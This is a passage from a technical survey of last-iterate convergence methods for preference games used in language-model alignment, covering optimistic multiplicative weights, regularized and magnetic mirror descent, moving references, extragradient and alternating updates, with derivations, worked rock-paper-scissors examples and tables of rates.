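| before the slow shift | 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| after the slow shift | 0.001 | 0.146 | 0.853 | 0.71 |

At η = 0.1, moving from the first policy to the second takes about 3,500 steps, and rock's probability falls to around 10⁻¹⁸ during the shift. Rock becomes a good response as soon as scissors is more common than paper, but its probability takes about half of the 3,500 steps to grow back to 0.001. By then, rock would win 85% of its comparisons against the current policy. Stopping training early in the shift would give a policy that is hard to exploit, but stopping near the end would give one much worse than the uniform starting policy.

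This calculation applies to the multiplicative-weights form of extragradient as well as to OMWU. With small steps, both methods differ from plain multiplicative weights only by small corrections, which reduce the divergence by roughly 2% before the slow shift begins. The calculation is an approximation for one game, not a theorem. The impossibility theorem of Cai, Farina and colleagues covers only optimistic methods, whereas the 1/√T lower bound covers extragradient. Euclidean extragradient also has the matching upper bound, so it cannot stall in this way. The geometry of the update seems to matter more here than whether the gradient is fresh or reused.

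### How the smallest equilibrium probability sets the speed

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain OMWU's slow phases by calculating how much progress each step makes. They study games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action and follow the accumulated payoffs instead of the probabilities. A function of these payoffs, which they call the energy, falls by exactly as much as the KL divergence from equilibrium. For small enough η, they prove that this decrease is between

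η²/20 and 5η²/4 times the variance of the payoffs,

where the variance is taken under each player's current policy and added over the two players.

The formula explains why the shift in the near-tied game is slow. When the policy is almost entirely paper and scissors, their payoffs differ by 0.01 and each player's variance is about 0.00002. The variance at the uniform policy is 0.018, several hundred times larger. Rock's payoff is very different from the other two for most of the shift, but it adds almost nothing to the variance because the policy almost never plays rock.

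Lazarsfeld and colleagues then bound the variance from below by σ_min²·w²·KL, where w is the smallest probability in either player's policy. The constant σ_min measures how strongly the payoffs respond to changes in the policies, and it is small when everyone is nearly indifferent. The KL divergence therefore shrinks by at least a fraction η²σ_min²w²/20 per step. Convergence can be slow because σ_min is tiny, even if the equilibrium is uniform, or because the equilibrium is close to a pure strategy, which makes w small near it, even if σ_min = 1/2.

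The smallest equilibrium probability, again called δ, determines how small w can get. An action that the equilibrium plays with probability δ contributes about δ·log(1/w) to the KL divergence when its current probability is w. Since OMWU keeps the divergence bounded, w cannot fall below roughly exp(−C/δ), where C depends on the starting point. The resulting guarantee is

KL after t steps ≤ 2·(initial KL)·exp(−(η²σ_min²/20)·exp(−2Λ/δ)·t),

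where Λ is the cross-entropy between the equilibrium and the starting policies. For two players with two actions each and a uniform start, Λ is 1.39. If δ = 0.1, the factor exp(−2Λ/δ) is about one trillionth.

This still improves on the rate of Wei and colleagues, whose bound has an extra leading factor that grows exponentially in 1/δ. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove a lower bound of similar form. For any horizon T, they construct a two-by-two game in which the divergence shrinks no faster than exp(−40η²·exp(−1/δ)·t) for all t up to T. These theorems require a very small step size η. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, η would have to be below about 0.0045, even after subtracting 1/2 from every payoff.

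Keeping the best iterate instead of the last one helps only by some measures. For every T, there is a two-by-two game in which every policy pair that OMWU produces up to round T, starting from uniform, has a total variation distance of at least 1/3 from equilibrium and a KL divergence of at least 1/9. No best-iterate rate in either measure can therefore hold for all two-by-two games. But when OMWU starts from uniform in a two-by-two game with an interior equilibrium, the smallest duality gap up to round T is at most of order √(log T / T). The previous bound was of order T^(−1/6). Lazarsfeld and colleagues conjecture that the new rate also holds in larger games.

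The two results are compatible. In the near-tied game, for example, the policy before the slow shift has a gap of only 0.016 but a total variation distance of 0.36 from equilibrium.

### Linear convergence in preference games

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for preference games. If some equilibrium policy gives every response positive probability, the last iterate of OMWU converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after a burn-in phase. This holds for any η below 1, even if the equilibrium is not unique.

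Among all equilibrium policies, OMWU converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy is uniform, this is the equilibrium policy with the highest entropy.

The speed depends on ε, the smallest probability in the limiting policy, and on C_P, an error-bound constant that compares the largest payoff advantage or disadvantage of any response with the policy's distance from equilibrium. After the burn-in, the divergence shrinks by a fraction of order η²ε³C_P² per step. The burn-in length is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/C_P, whereas in the analysis of Wei and colleagues it is exponential in 1/ε.

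Chen and colleagues obtain the polynomial bound by analysing how rare responses recover. A response with a tiny probability contributes little to the variance, but its probability grows exponentially while it is doing well, so the policy leaves the slow region after a limited time. In the near-tied game, each slow shift likewise takes thousands of steps, but the faster parts of every circuit reduce the divergence by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the tie gets closer. Near the equilibrium, at η = 0.1, extragradient halves the divergence about every 28,000 steps, compared with about 830 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. This 34-fold slowdown is far smaller than one exponential in 1/ε would be.

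The polynomial bound is probably compatible with the exponential lower bound of Lazarsfeld and colleagues, although the two appear to contradict each other. The likely explanation is that their lower bound applies to a game chosen after the horizon T is fixed, and does not cover rounds after T. Both theorems can be true if the burn-in in that game lasts longer than T.

Chen and colleagues favour OMWU for language models because it works directly on logits. OGDA needs an orthogonal projection onto the probability simplex, which is impractical for a neural network. Using OMWU instead means giving up OGDA's uniform 1/√T guarantee and accepting that convergence can be very slow.

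The assumption about the equilibrium is also hard to satisfy for language models. Every response would have to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, including garbled ones that almost any reader would reject. Even if such an equilibrium existed, ε could not exceed one divided by the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so a burn-in bound that grows like 1/ε⁶ is too large to be useful. The theorem is more informative about a small set of good responses that beat one another in cycles.

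## How does regularization make mirror descent converge, and can its bias be removed?

Mirror descent spirals away from a mixed equilibrium because every step adds some outward drift and nothing pulls the policy back. A penalty on the distance from a fixed reference policy can pull it back. Mirror descent then converges with one gradient per step and no trial step, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original one.

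### The regularized game

Choose a reference policy π_ref that gives every response positive probability, and a penalty strength β above zero. Zhou and colleagues write the regularized preference game as

V_β(π₁, π₂) = π₁ᵀPπ₂ − β·KL(π₁, π_ref) + β·KL(π₂, π_ref).

The first player maximizes this value and the second minimizes it, so each loses payoff by moving away from the reference. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model that training starts from, and developers commonly use a KL penalty of this kind anyway to keep the trained model from moving too far from it.

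To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent's policy fixed at π. The best reply maximizes expected payoff minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. This is the same problem as a mirror descent update, with π_ref in place of the current policy and 1/β in place of the step size, so the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp((Pπ)(y)/β). At a symmetric equilibrium, the best reply to π_β is π_β itself. In logits, and ignoring a constant added to every logit,

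θ_β = θ_ref + Pπ_β/β.

The policy that solves this equation is the regularized equilibrium, also called a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). If one response earns 0.1 more than another against π_β, the equilibrium multiplies the ratio of their reference probabilities by exp(0.1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 0.1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.01.

The equation has only one solution. If π and ρ both solved it, subtracting one equation from the other and averaging over π − ρ would give

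KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π) = (π − ρ)ᵀP(π − ρ)/β.

The right side is zero because P plus its transpose is 1 in every entry and the entries of π − ρ sum to zero. Both divergences are therefore zero, so the two policies are the same.

### The pull and the drift

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the reference a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. Each update maximizes

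Σ π(y)(Pπₜ)(y) − β·KL(π, π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ),

which in logits gives

θₜ₊₁ = (θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπₜ)/(1 + ηβ).

Sokota and colleagues show that this is ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with step size η/(1 + ηβ), so it takes no more computation per step.

The game xy shows how the pull works. Add a penalty of βx²/2 for the first player and βy²/2 for the second, which leaves the equilibrium at (0, 0). The update becomes

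x′ = (x − ηy)/(1 + ηβ), y′ = (y + ηx)/(1 + ηβ),

and each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 + η²)/(1 + ηβ)² ≈ 1 + η² − 2ηβ.

The drift is still η², but the pull from regularization is proportional to η, so it exceeds the drift once the step is small enough, here when η is below roughly 2β. The unregularized game has no term of order η, which is why smaller steps never helped.

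In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a KL divergence of 0.0702 from the uniform equilibrium. With η = 0.4, an unregularized step raises the divergence to 0.0710, while a magnetic step from the same point, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, lowers it to 0.0658.

The penalty also makes older payoffs count less. If we unroll the logit formula, a payoff from k rounds ago has weight η/(1 + ηβ)ᵏ in the current logits. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a learner that starts at the reference never changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This bound limits the kind of delay that stalls optimistic multiplicative weights, but it is loose when β is small (at β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰).

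### The theorem and its step-size ceiling

Sokota and colleagues prove that if the game is monotone with Lipschitz constant L and η is at most β/L², the last iterate converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium. In a preference game,

KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_β, πₜ)/(1 + ηβ).

The ceiling on η comes from using slightly outdated payoffs. For the preference game, the update formula and the fixed-point equation together give an exact expression for the change in divergence, KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π_β, πₜ), as the sum of three terms:

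| term | source |
|---|---|
| −ηβ[KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) + KL(πₜ₊₁, π_β)] | the penalty |
| −KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) | the length of the step |
| +η(πₜ₊₁ − π_β)ᵀP(πₜ − πₜ₊₁) | payoffs measured at πₜ instead of πₜ₊₁ |

Only the last term can be positive. It would vanish if the update used the payoffs at the policy it produces, as the proximal point method does, and then any step size would work.

Let a be the total absolute change in probability from πₜ to πₜ₊₁, and c the total from πₜ₊₁ to π_β. The last term is at most ηLac ≤ a²/2 + η²L²c²/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the step-length term is at least a²/2 in size, so it cancels the first part. The penalty must cancel the second part. Its second divergence contributes at least ηβc²/2, which is enough only if η²L² ≤ ηβ, or η ≤ β/L². The rest of the penalty is −ηβ·KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁), and moving it to the left side gives the factor 1/(1 + ηβ).

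With L = 1/2, the step size limit in a preference game is 4β. At that step size, the guaranteed contraction factor per step is 1/(1 + 4β²), so halving β roughly quadruples the number of steps needed. Extragradient can use a step size that does not shrink with β, which can make it faster when the penalty is weak.

In the regularized game xy, where L = 1, the proof's limit on the step size is tight. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by (1 + η²)/(1 + ηβ)², which is at most 1/(1 + ηβ) exactly when η ≤ β and is smallest at η = β. Larger steps still converge if η is below 2β/(1 − β²), but more slowly. With β = 0.1, the best step is 0.1, which shrinks the squared distance by 1% per step, and steps above 0.202 diverge. On small matrix games built from positions in the board game Diplomacy, however, Sokota and colleagues found that steps above the theorem's limit converged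 faster than those within it.

The ceiling disappears in continuous time because the payoffs are never out of date. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove that with this penalty the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls at least as fast as exp(−βt), even though the unregularized learner cycles forever. They also extend the result to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker.

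### How far off is the regularized equilibrium?

The definition of equilibrium bounds the harm. Nobody can gain in the regularized game by switching from π_β to another policy π′, so V_β(π′, π_β) ≤ 1/2. Rearranging,

π′ᵀPπ_β − 1/2 ≤ β·[KL(π′, π_ref) − KL(π_β, π_ref)] ≤ β·KL(π′, π_ref).

If the reference is uniform over n responses, every policy's KL divergence from it is at most log n. The duality gap of π_β in the original game is therefore at most 2β log n. With three responses and β = 0.1, this bound is about 0.22.

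For language models, the bound in terms of n is nearly useless. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, log n is about 1,080, so the bound constrains nothing unless β is below 0.0005. The inequality with KL(π′, π_ref) is more informative, and it holds for any reference. It implies that the regularized equilibrium π_β can lose badly only to policies that are very unlike the reference. At β = 0.01, for example, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 10 can win at most 60% of comparisons against π_β.

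In rock-paper-scissors, a uniform reference causes no bias. Every response earns 1/2 against the uniform policy, so the term Pπ/β adds the same constant to every logit and the uniform policy solves the fixed-point equation for any β. In general, the penalty causes no bias exactly when the reference is an equilibrium of the original game. The regularized equilibrium gives every response positive probability, so if it is also an equilibrium of the original game, all payoffs against it are equal and its logits match those of the reference.

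A skewed reference does cause bias. Let it be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which has a gap of 0.30. Solving the fixed-point equation numerically gives:

| β | regularized equilibrium (rock, paper, scissors) | duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.465, 0.346, 0.189) | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | (0.326, 0.386, 0.288) | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | (0.331, 0.339, 0.330) | 0.0086 |

At β = 1, the solution is still close to the reference. At β = 0.1, paper has become the most common response because it beats rock, which the reference favours, and scissors is the best reply. For small β, the bias is roughly proportional to β.

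The effect of β depends on its size relative to the winning margins. If people prefer each winner only 51% of the time, the margins are fifty times smaller than in the ordinary game, so β = 0.02 produces the same policy as β = 1 does there. That policy's duality gap is only about 0.006, but its mixture of responses mostly reflects the reference policy rather than the preferences. A developer who wants the equilibrium because it represents a divided population fairly therefore can't rely on a small duality gap alone.

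### Lowering β

A smaller β reduces the bias but slows the guaranteed convergence. To guarantee a gap of 0.01 in a three-response game with a uniform reference, the bound requires β ≈ 0.0046. At the largest step size it allows, the theorem then guarantees only that the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of e about every 12,000 steps.

Starting with a large β and reducing it during the run avoids some of this slowdown, because the early steps can be large. But the step size has to fall with β, on a compatible schedule. Abe, Ariu and colleagues describe the known conditions on such schedules as somewhat complex in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023), and argue that the difficulty of choosing a step size often makes these methods slow.

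Perolat and colleagues tried the approach with a neural network on Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. They reduced β exponentially from 1 to a target value and tested several targets. The best target, 0.05, gave a duality gap of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the method that trains a second network to imitate the average strategy. With lower targets their method could diverge, as the theory predicts if the step size is too large for the remaining penalty.

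### Moving the reference

Since the bias vanishes when the reference is an equilibrium, the other remedy is to improve the reference. Solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat with the same β. If πₖ is the reference in round k, the fixed-point equation for the next solution is

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y)·exp((Pπₖ₊₁)(y)/β).

This is a multiplicative weights update with step size 1/β, except that it uses the payoffs at the new policy instead of the current one. It is therefore the proximal point method with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The penalty turns that method's implicit equation into a game that mirror descent can solve.

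The distance to an original equilibrium π* falls in every round. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π* and over πₖ₊₁ gives two equations with the same normalizing constant. Eliminating it leaves

KL(π*, πₖ₊₁) = KL(π*, πₖ) − KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) − (1/β)(π*ᵀPπₖ₊₁ − 1/2).

The last bracket is never negative, because π* is an equilibrium policy. The divergence therefore falls by at least KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ), the distance the reference moved. It stops falling only when the reference stops moving. The reference is then its own regularized equilibrium, which makes it an equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for two separate players.

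The same identity holds with any policy in place of π*. Summing it over K rounds from a uniform start shows that the average of the K solutions has a duality gap of at most 2β(log n)/K. Each additional round therefore shrinks the bias bound without reducing β.

Starting from the skewed reference with β = 0.1, the successive solutions in rock-paper-scissors are:

| rounds | KL divergence from uniform | duality gap |
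|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0702 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.0073 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

Three rounds at β = 0.1 reach about the same gap as solving once at β = 0.01, but take far fewer steps. With the step size at its ceiling for β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that 100 steps shrink the divergence from the current solution by a factor of 50, so three rounds take about 300 steps. The same reduction at β = 0.01 takes about 9,800 steps.

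A round must not be too short, though. If the reference moved to the current policy after every step, θ_ref would equal θₜ and the update would reduce to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (η/(1 + ηβ))·Pπₜ.

That is plain multiplicative weights with a slightly smaller step, and its iterates spiral outward. The reference has to stay fixed long enough for the policy to get close to the regularized equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues compared both remedies on four small games of hidden information, including two kinds of poker. One version of magnetic mirror descent lowered β and the step size together, while the other kept them constant and let the reference trail behind the current policy. The last iterate approached equilibrium in both versions. Both performed about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimization, the standard family of poker algorithms, but CFR+, an improved version of it, performed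 best. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because they apply the update separately at each decision point.

### Regularized Nash dynamics and Stratego

Perolat and colleagues introduced the moving reference in 2020. They proved that the sequence of exact solutions converges to an equilibrium if all equilibria are interior, and conjectured that it does so in general. In their neural-network experiment on Leduc poker, they replaced the reference every 75,000 steps. To avoid an abrupt change in the payoffs, they shifted gradually from the old penalty to the new one over the first half of each period. The method converged even with a very strong penalty, so β needs less careful tuning than with a decreasing schedule.

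The approach later became known as regularized Nash dynamics. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its use in DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego, in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. DeepNash repeats three steps:

- It adds the penalty to the rewards, using the current reference policy.
- It trains a neural network on the modified game until the policy settles. The training rule approximates the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights.
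- It makes the resulting policy the new reference.

DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego through self-play alone, without searching ahead during a game. The paper reports convergence to an approximate equilibrium, but Stratego is too large to compute an exact best response, so the results against people are firmer evidence. They show that the method still works when a large network approximates the policy, but they don't show that the final policy was close to equilibrium.

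DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human player by a large margin and used orders of magnitude less computation and data than earlier efforts. Ataraxos combines self-play training with search during play, so its success does not show how much any particular training rule contributed.

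Sokota and colleagues point out that the version Perolat and colleagues analysed bases the policy on a running total of payoffs. This total can grow without limit, which makes it awkward for a neural network to estimate, while magnetic mirror descent only needs bounded quantities. Magnetic mirror descent was also much faster in Leduc poker without neural networks. The earlier method's best result was an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations, and magnetic mirror descent reached that level in fewer than 1,000.

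They also turned magnetic mirror descent into a deep-learning method by changing the KL term in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, they trained a separate network to exploit each finished policy. More training reliably made the magnetic version harder to exploit, but did not reliably do so for ordinary PPO. The magnetic version also won the head-to-head matches. A perfect opponent might win more than the exploiting network did, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

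### Perturbed mirror descent and its rates

Abe and colleagues give the first convergence rate for the whole procedure in gradient steps, which neither the 2020 convergence proof nor the KL identity provides. Their algorithm, adaptively perturbed mirror descent, runs mirror descent with a penalty of constant strength and replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals. When the reference is fixed and the penalty and the step use the same divergence, an equivalence proved by Sokota and colleagues implies that this update differs from magnetic mirror descent only in step size. Abe and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as essentially different, because their update adds the penalty's gradient at the current policy instead of handling the penalty exactly.

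The rate applies when both the penalty and the step use squared Euclidean distance. After T steps, the gap of the last iterate is of order (log T)/√T, close to the 1/√T of extragradient. The proof bounds the gap of each new reference by the sum of two distances:

- The distance from the new reference to the exact solution of its round. This shrinks exponentially with the length of the round, so about log T steps are enough.
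- The distance from the old reference to that solution. After K rounds it is of order 1/√K, for much the same reason as the trial steps of extragradient shrink: their squares have a finite sum.

With rounds of length log T, there are T/log T of them, which gives the rate.

For the KL divergence, which suits a softmax policy, Abe and colleagues prove convergence but no overall rate, and they assume that every round is solved exactly. Their result covers equilibria that give some responses zero probability, a case where Perolat and colleagues had only conjectured convergence. Wang and colleagues apply the moving reference to language models, as does a related method, COMAL.

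In experiments with three-player versions of rock-paper-scissors and with random games of up to 50 actions, the perturbed method beat both multiplicative weights and its optimistic form. The Euclidean version was the fastest. Optimistic multiplicative weights is a weak baseline, so these results do not establish how the method compares with Euclidean extragradient.

With noisy gradients, the guaranteed rate slows to order (log T)/T^(1/10). Each round then needs about T^(4/5) steps to average out the noise, which leaves only T^(1/5) rounds. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many steps. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) improves the rates to 1/T with exact gradients and 1/T^(1/7) with noisy ones, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the noisy bound then takes about 128 times as many steps.

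## Why can extragradient still be faster in a regularized game?

With a penalty of strength β, mirror descent and extragradient both converge linearly, but extragradient can be faster because it allows a larger step size η. A table by Zhou and colleagues lists an error of order (1/(1 + ηβ))ᵀ for one mirror descent method and (1 − ηβ)ᵀ for their own extragradient method, EGPO, which are nearly equal when ηβ is small. Mirror descent, however, needs a step size of order β/L², so its error shrinks by a fraction of order β²/L² per step. Extragradient allows a step size of order 1/L, which gives a fraction of order β/L. When β is a hundredth of L, extragradient needs about a hundredth as many updates.

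### One step size for two kinds of motion

A small example with three numbers is enough to show this. The first player chooses w and x to minimize, and the second chooses y to maximize,

Lxy + (β/2)(w² + x² − y²).

The equilibrium is at zero. The players interact only through x and y, which circle the equilibrium as in the game xy while the penalty pulls them inward. The opponent's choices don't affect w, so only the penalty moves it. The gradient field has eigenvalue β for w and eigenvalues β ± iL for the pair (x, y).

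A step of gradient descent-ascent multiplies w² by (1 − ηβ)² and x² + y² by

(1 − ηβ)² + η²L².

The second factor is smallest at η = β/(β² + L²), where it equals L²/(L² + β²). With β = 0.01 and L = 1, the best step size is about 0.01 and the factor is 1/1.0001. Cutting the squared error by a factor of a million takes ln(10⁶)/ln(1.0001) = 13.8155/0.000099995, or about 138,000 steps. If η exceeds 0.02, the pair spirals outward.

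An extragradient update multiplies each mode by 1 − ηλ + η²λ², where λ is that mode's eigenvalue. With η = 0.5, the multiplier for w is 1 − 0.005 + 0.000025 = 0.995025, and its square is 0.99007. For the rotating pair, the multiplier is 0.745 − 0.495i, whose squared absolute value is 0.555 + 0.245 = 0.800.

| | gradient descent-ascent | extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| step size | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| factor on w² | 0.99980 | 0.99007 |
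| factor on x² + y² | 0.99990 | 0.80009 |
| updates for a millionfold reduction | 138,000 | 1,400 |
| gradients | 138,000 | 2,800 |

The rotating pair needs only 62 extragradient updates, and the other 1,300 or so are needed for w. The trial step keeps x and y stable at a step size fifty times larger, which makes w move fifty times faster even though the trial step has almost no direct effect on it.

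The one-gradient method is still slow when it handles the penalty exactly, as magnetic mirror descent does. As shown in the previous section, its best factor for the regularized game xy with L = 1 is 1/(1 + β²), which is again 1/1.0001 at β = 0.01.

### The predictive update

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, proved the corresponding result for multiplicative weights. They call their method the predictive update. For one learner playing itself in a preference game, with a general reference policy, Zhou and colleagues write it in logits as

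θ̂ₜ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπₜ,

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ̂ₜ.

The second line repeats the first but uses the payoffs against the trial policy π̂ₜ. Cen and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from mirror-prox, which would also recompute the penalty's gradient at the trial policy.

They start from an implicit version that uses the payoffs at πₜ₊₁ itself. It shrinks the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium π_β by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step for every η up to 1/β, and at η = 1/β it lands on π_β in one step. That is no use as an algorithm, since the update at η = 1/β is just the equilibrium equation. The predictive update keeps the rate but needs a smaller step. If a is the largest absolute payoff and

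η ≤ 1/(β + 2a),

then after t updates the divergence is at most (1 − ηβ)ᵗ times its initial value. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff in a preference game makes a at most 1/2, so the condition becomes η ≤ 1/(1 + β).

A short calculation shows why the ceiling no longer shrinks with β. Subtract the equation for π_β from the second line and average over π̂ₜ − π_β. The game drops out because (π̂ₜ − π_β)ᵀP(π̂ₜ − π_β) = 0, which leaves

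KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) = (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β, πₜ) − ηβ·KL(π̂ₜ, π_β) − (1 − ηβ)KL(π̂ₜ, πₜ) + KL(π̂ₜ, πₜ₊₁).

Only the last term can raise the divergence above the promised rate. It measures how far the trial policy misses the new policy. The two lines of the update differ only by ηP(π̂ₜ − πₜ), so if b is the total absolute change in probability from πₜ to π̂ₜ, the miss is at most η²L²b²/2 by the same argument as in the unregularized case. By Pinsker's inequality, the term for the trial step's own length lowers the divergence by at least (1 − ηβ)b²/2. The rate therefore holds whenever

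η²L² ≤ 1 − ηβ.

In mirror descent, only the penalty can cancel the corresponding error, so the step size has to shrink with β. In extragradient, the length of the trial step cancels the error, so the penalty can produce convergence instead. With L = 1/2, this calculation allows step sizes close to 2 when β is small, about twice the limit in the theorem.

At β = 0.01, the magnetic mirror descent theorem allows η = 0.04 and guarantees a millionfold reduction in the KL divergence after about 34,500 steps. The theorem for the predictive update guarantees the same reduction after about 1,390 updates, or 2,800 gradients. The saving grows as β shrinks. In the three-response game with β ≈ 0.0046, the guarantee for mirror descent shrinks the divergence by a factor of e every 12,000 steps, while the guarantee for the predictive update does so every 220 updates or so, or 440 gradients.

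These are guarantees, and actual runs can be faster. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference and β = 0.01, iterates that start anywhere near the equilibrium rotate around it. Mirror descent at its best step size, 0.12, takes about 11,500 steps for a millionfold reduction. The predictive update at η = 0.99 takes about 140 updates, because its trial step adds a pull toward the equilibrium.

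To approximate an equilibrium of the original game, Cen and colleagues set β proportional to ε/log n, where ε is the target duality gap and n is the number of actions. Their method then needs on the order of 1/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. Mirror descent with the same choice of β needs on the order of 1/ε², because its step count scales with 1/β². Their result does not require a unique equilibrium, nor does it depend on the smallest equilibrium probability, which made the rates for unregularized optimistic multiplicative weights so slow. The number of updates needed to solve the regularized game depends on n only through log log n. Even with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses and a uniform starting policy and reference, the initial KL divergence is at most about 1,080. At β = 0.01, reducing that to 1 takes about 700 updates.

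The theorem also covers an optimistic version, which computes only one gradient per iteration because it reuses the payoffs from the previous trial policy. Its largest permitted step size is about half that of extragradient, so the two versions have roughly equal guarantees per gradient. On random games with 100 actions per player and η = 0.1 for both, they produced almost identical curves, and the optimistic version computed half as many gradients.

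### Could another method be much faster?

Not in the worst case, if it uses only gradients. Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Convex Concave Saddle Point Problems*, construct games on which every first-order method needs at least of order

√(L₁/μ₁ + L²/(μ₁μ₂) + L₂/μ₂) · log(1/ε)

iterations. Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the smallest curvatures of the two players' own terms, L₁ and L₂ the largest, and L measures how strongly the players interact. When both penalties are quadratic with strength β, all four curvatures equal β and the bound is of order (L/β) log(1/ε), which extragradient achieves. The bound covers methods that combine all past gradients, update the players in turn, or run one player's optimization to near completion before moving the other. A bound of the same order, L/√(μ₁μ₂) times log(1/ε), holds for bilinear games even if the method can handle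 each penalty exactly.

These worst cases arise only when the players interact weakly in some directions. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier bound that also depends on the smallest singular value of the interaction matrix and becomes a constant when all singular values are equal. This fits the example above, where the rotating pair alone took 62 updates.

Extragradient is no longer optimal if a penalty is much more curved in some directions than in others. The lower bound on the number of steps contains the square root of L₁/μ₁, while the number extragradient needs grows with L₁/μ₁ itself. *On Linear Convergence in Smooth Convex-Concave Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization* (2024) gives sharper lower bounds for games with bilinear interaction, and what it describes as the first algorithm to match them. All of these bounds assume Euclidean geometry. The KL penalty has unbounded curvature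 near zero probability, so the bounds don't strictly apply to softmax policies and are only a guide there.

### Alternating updates

Letting the players move in turn requires fewer gradients than adding a trial step. In the unregularized game xy, alternating updates follow an ellipse instead of spiralling outward, so the penalty doesn't have to counteract any drift. With the penalty, each round multiplies the rotating pair's distance from equilibrium by 1 − ηβ on average, provided η²L² < 4(1 − ηβ). At β = 0.01 and η = 0.5, reducing the squared error by a factor of a million takes about 1,400 rounds. Each round uses one gradient per player, so the total is half what extragradient needs.

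The comparison is less favourable when the penalty is unevenly curved. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove bounds for all three schemes. If β is the smallest curvature of each player's own term and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, the number of steps is, up to constants and log(1/ε),

| scheme | steps |
|---|---|
| simultaneous descent-ascent | κ + (L/β)² |
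| alternating descent-ascent | at most κ + (L/β)√κ |
| extragradient | at least κ + L/β |

In the three-number example κ = 1, so the bounds for alternating updates and extragradient are of the same order. For larger κ, the bound for alternating updates falls between those for simultaneous updates and extragradient. Lee and colleagues also tuned the methods on random quadratic games with 100 variables per player. In one setting, the curvatures and interaction strengths both ranged from 0.01 to 1, and each method ran until the squared distance to equilibrium was below 10⁻⁴. Simultaneous updates took about 104,000 gradients on average, alternating updates 568, extragradient 309 and the optimistic update 281. With the smallest values raised to 0.1 and a stricter target of 10⁻⁸, alternating updates took 106 gradients and extragradient 134.

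Their own method needed fewer gradients than any of these in both settings, 139 and 63. It updates the players in turn, but computes each gradient at a point slightly beyond the other player's latest move. They prove that it matches the order of extragradient's lower bound with half as many gradients per iteration, and that it converges even without a penalty.

Alternating updates need two models even in a preference game, so the choice there is between computing a second gradient and storing a second model. For very large models, memory may well be a tighter limit than compute.

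### When the second gradient changes nothing

Suppose each response has a score r(y) and

P(y, y′) = 1/2 + r(y) − r(y′).

The payoff of response y against a policy π is then 1/2 + r(y) minus the average score of π. Changing the opponent's policy shifts every payoff by the same amount, and adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output. The payoffs at the trial policy therefore lead to the same new policy as the payoffs at the current one. The predictive update produces the same iterates as mirror descent with the same η, so computing the second gradient is wasted work.

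The usual ceiling on mirror descent's step size also disappears in this game. With η = 1/β in the logit update above, a single step from any starting policy gives θ_ref + r/β, up to a constant, which is the regularized equilibrium. The usual limit of 4β is much stricter than necessary here because L measures how much the payoffs change, including changes that affect all responses equally.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure the part of the preferences that does matter. They approximate the payoff table by a sum of one function of each response and take the smallest achievable value of the largest error. Call this number s. It is zero for additive preferences and 1/2 for rock-paper-scissors. Checking triples of responses gives an estimate. Find the largest value of

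|P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) − 3/2|
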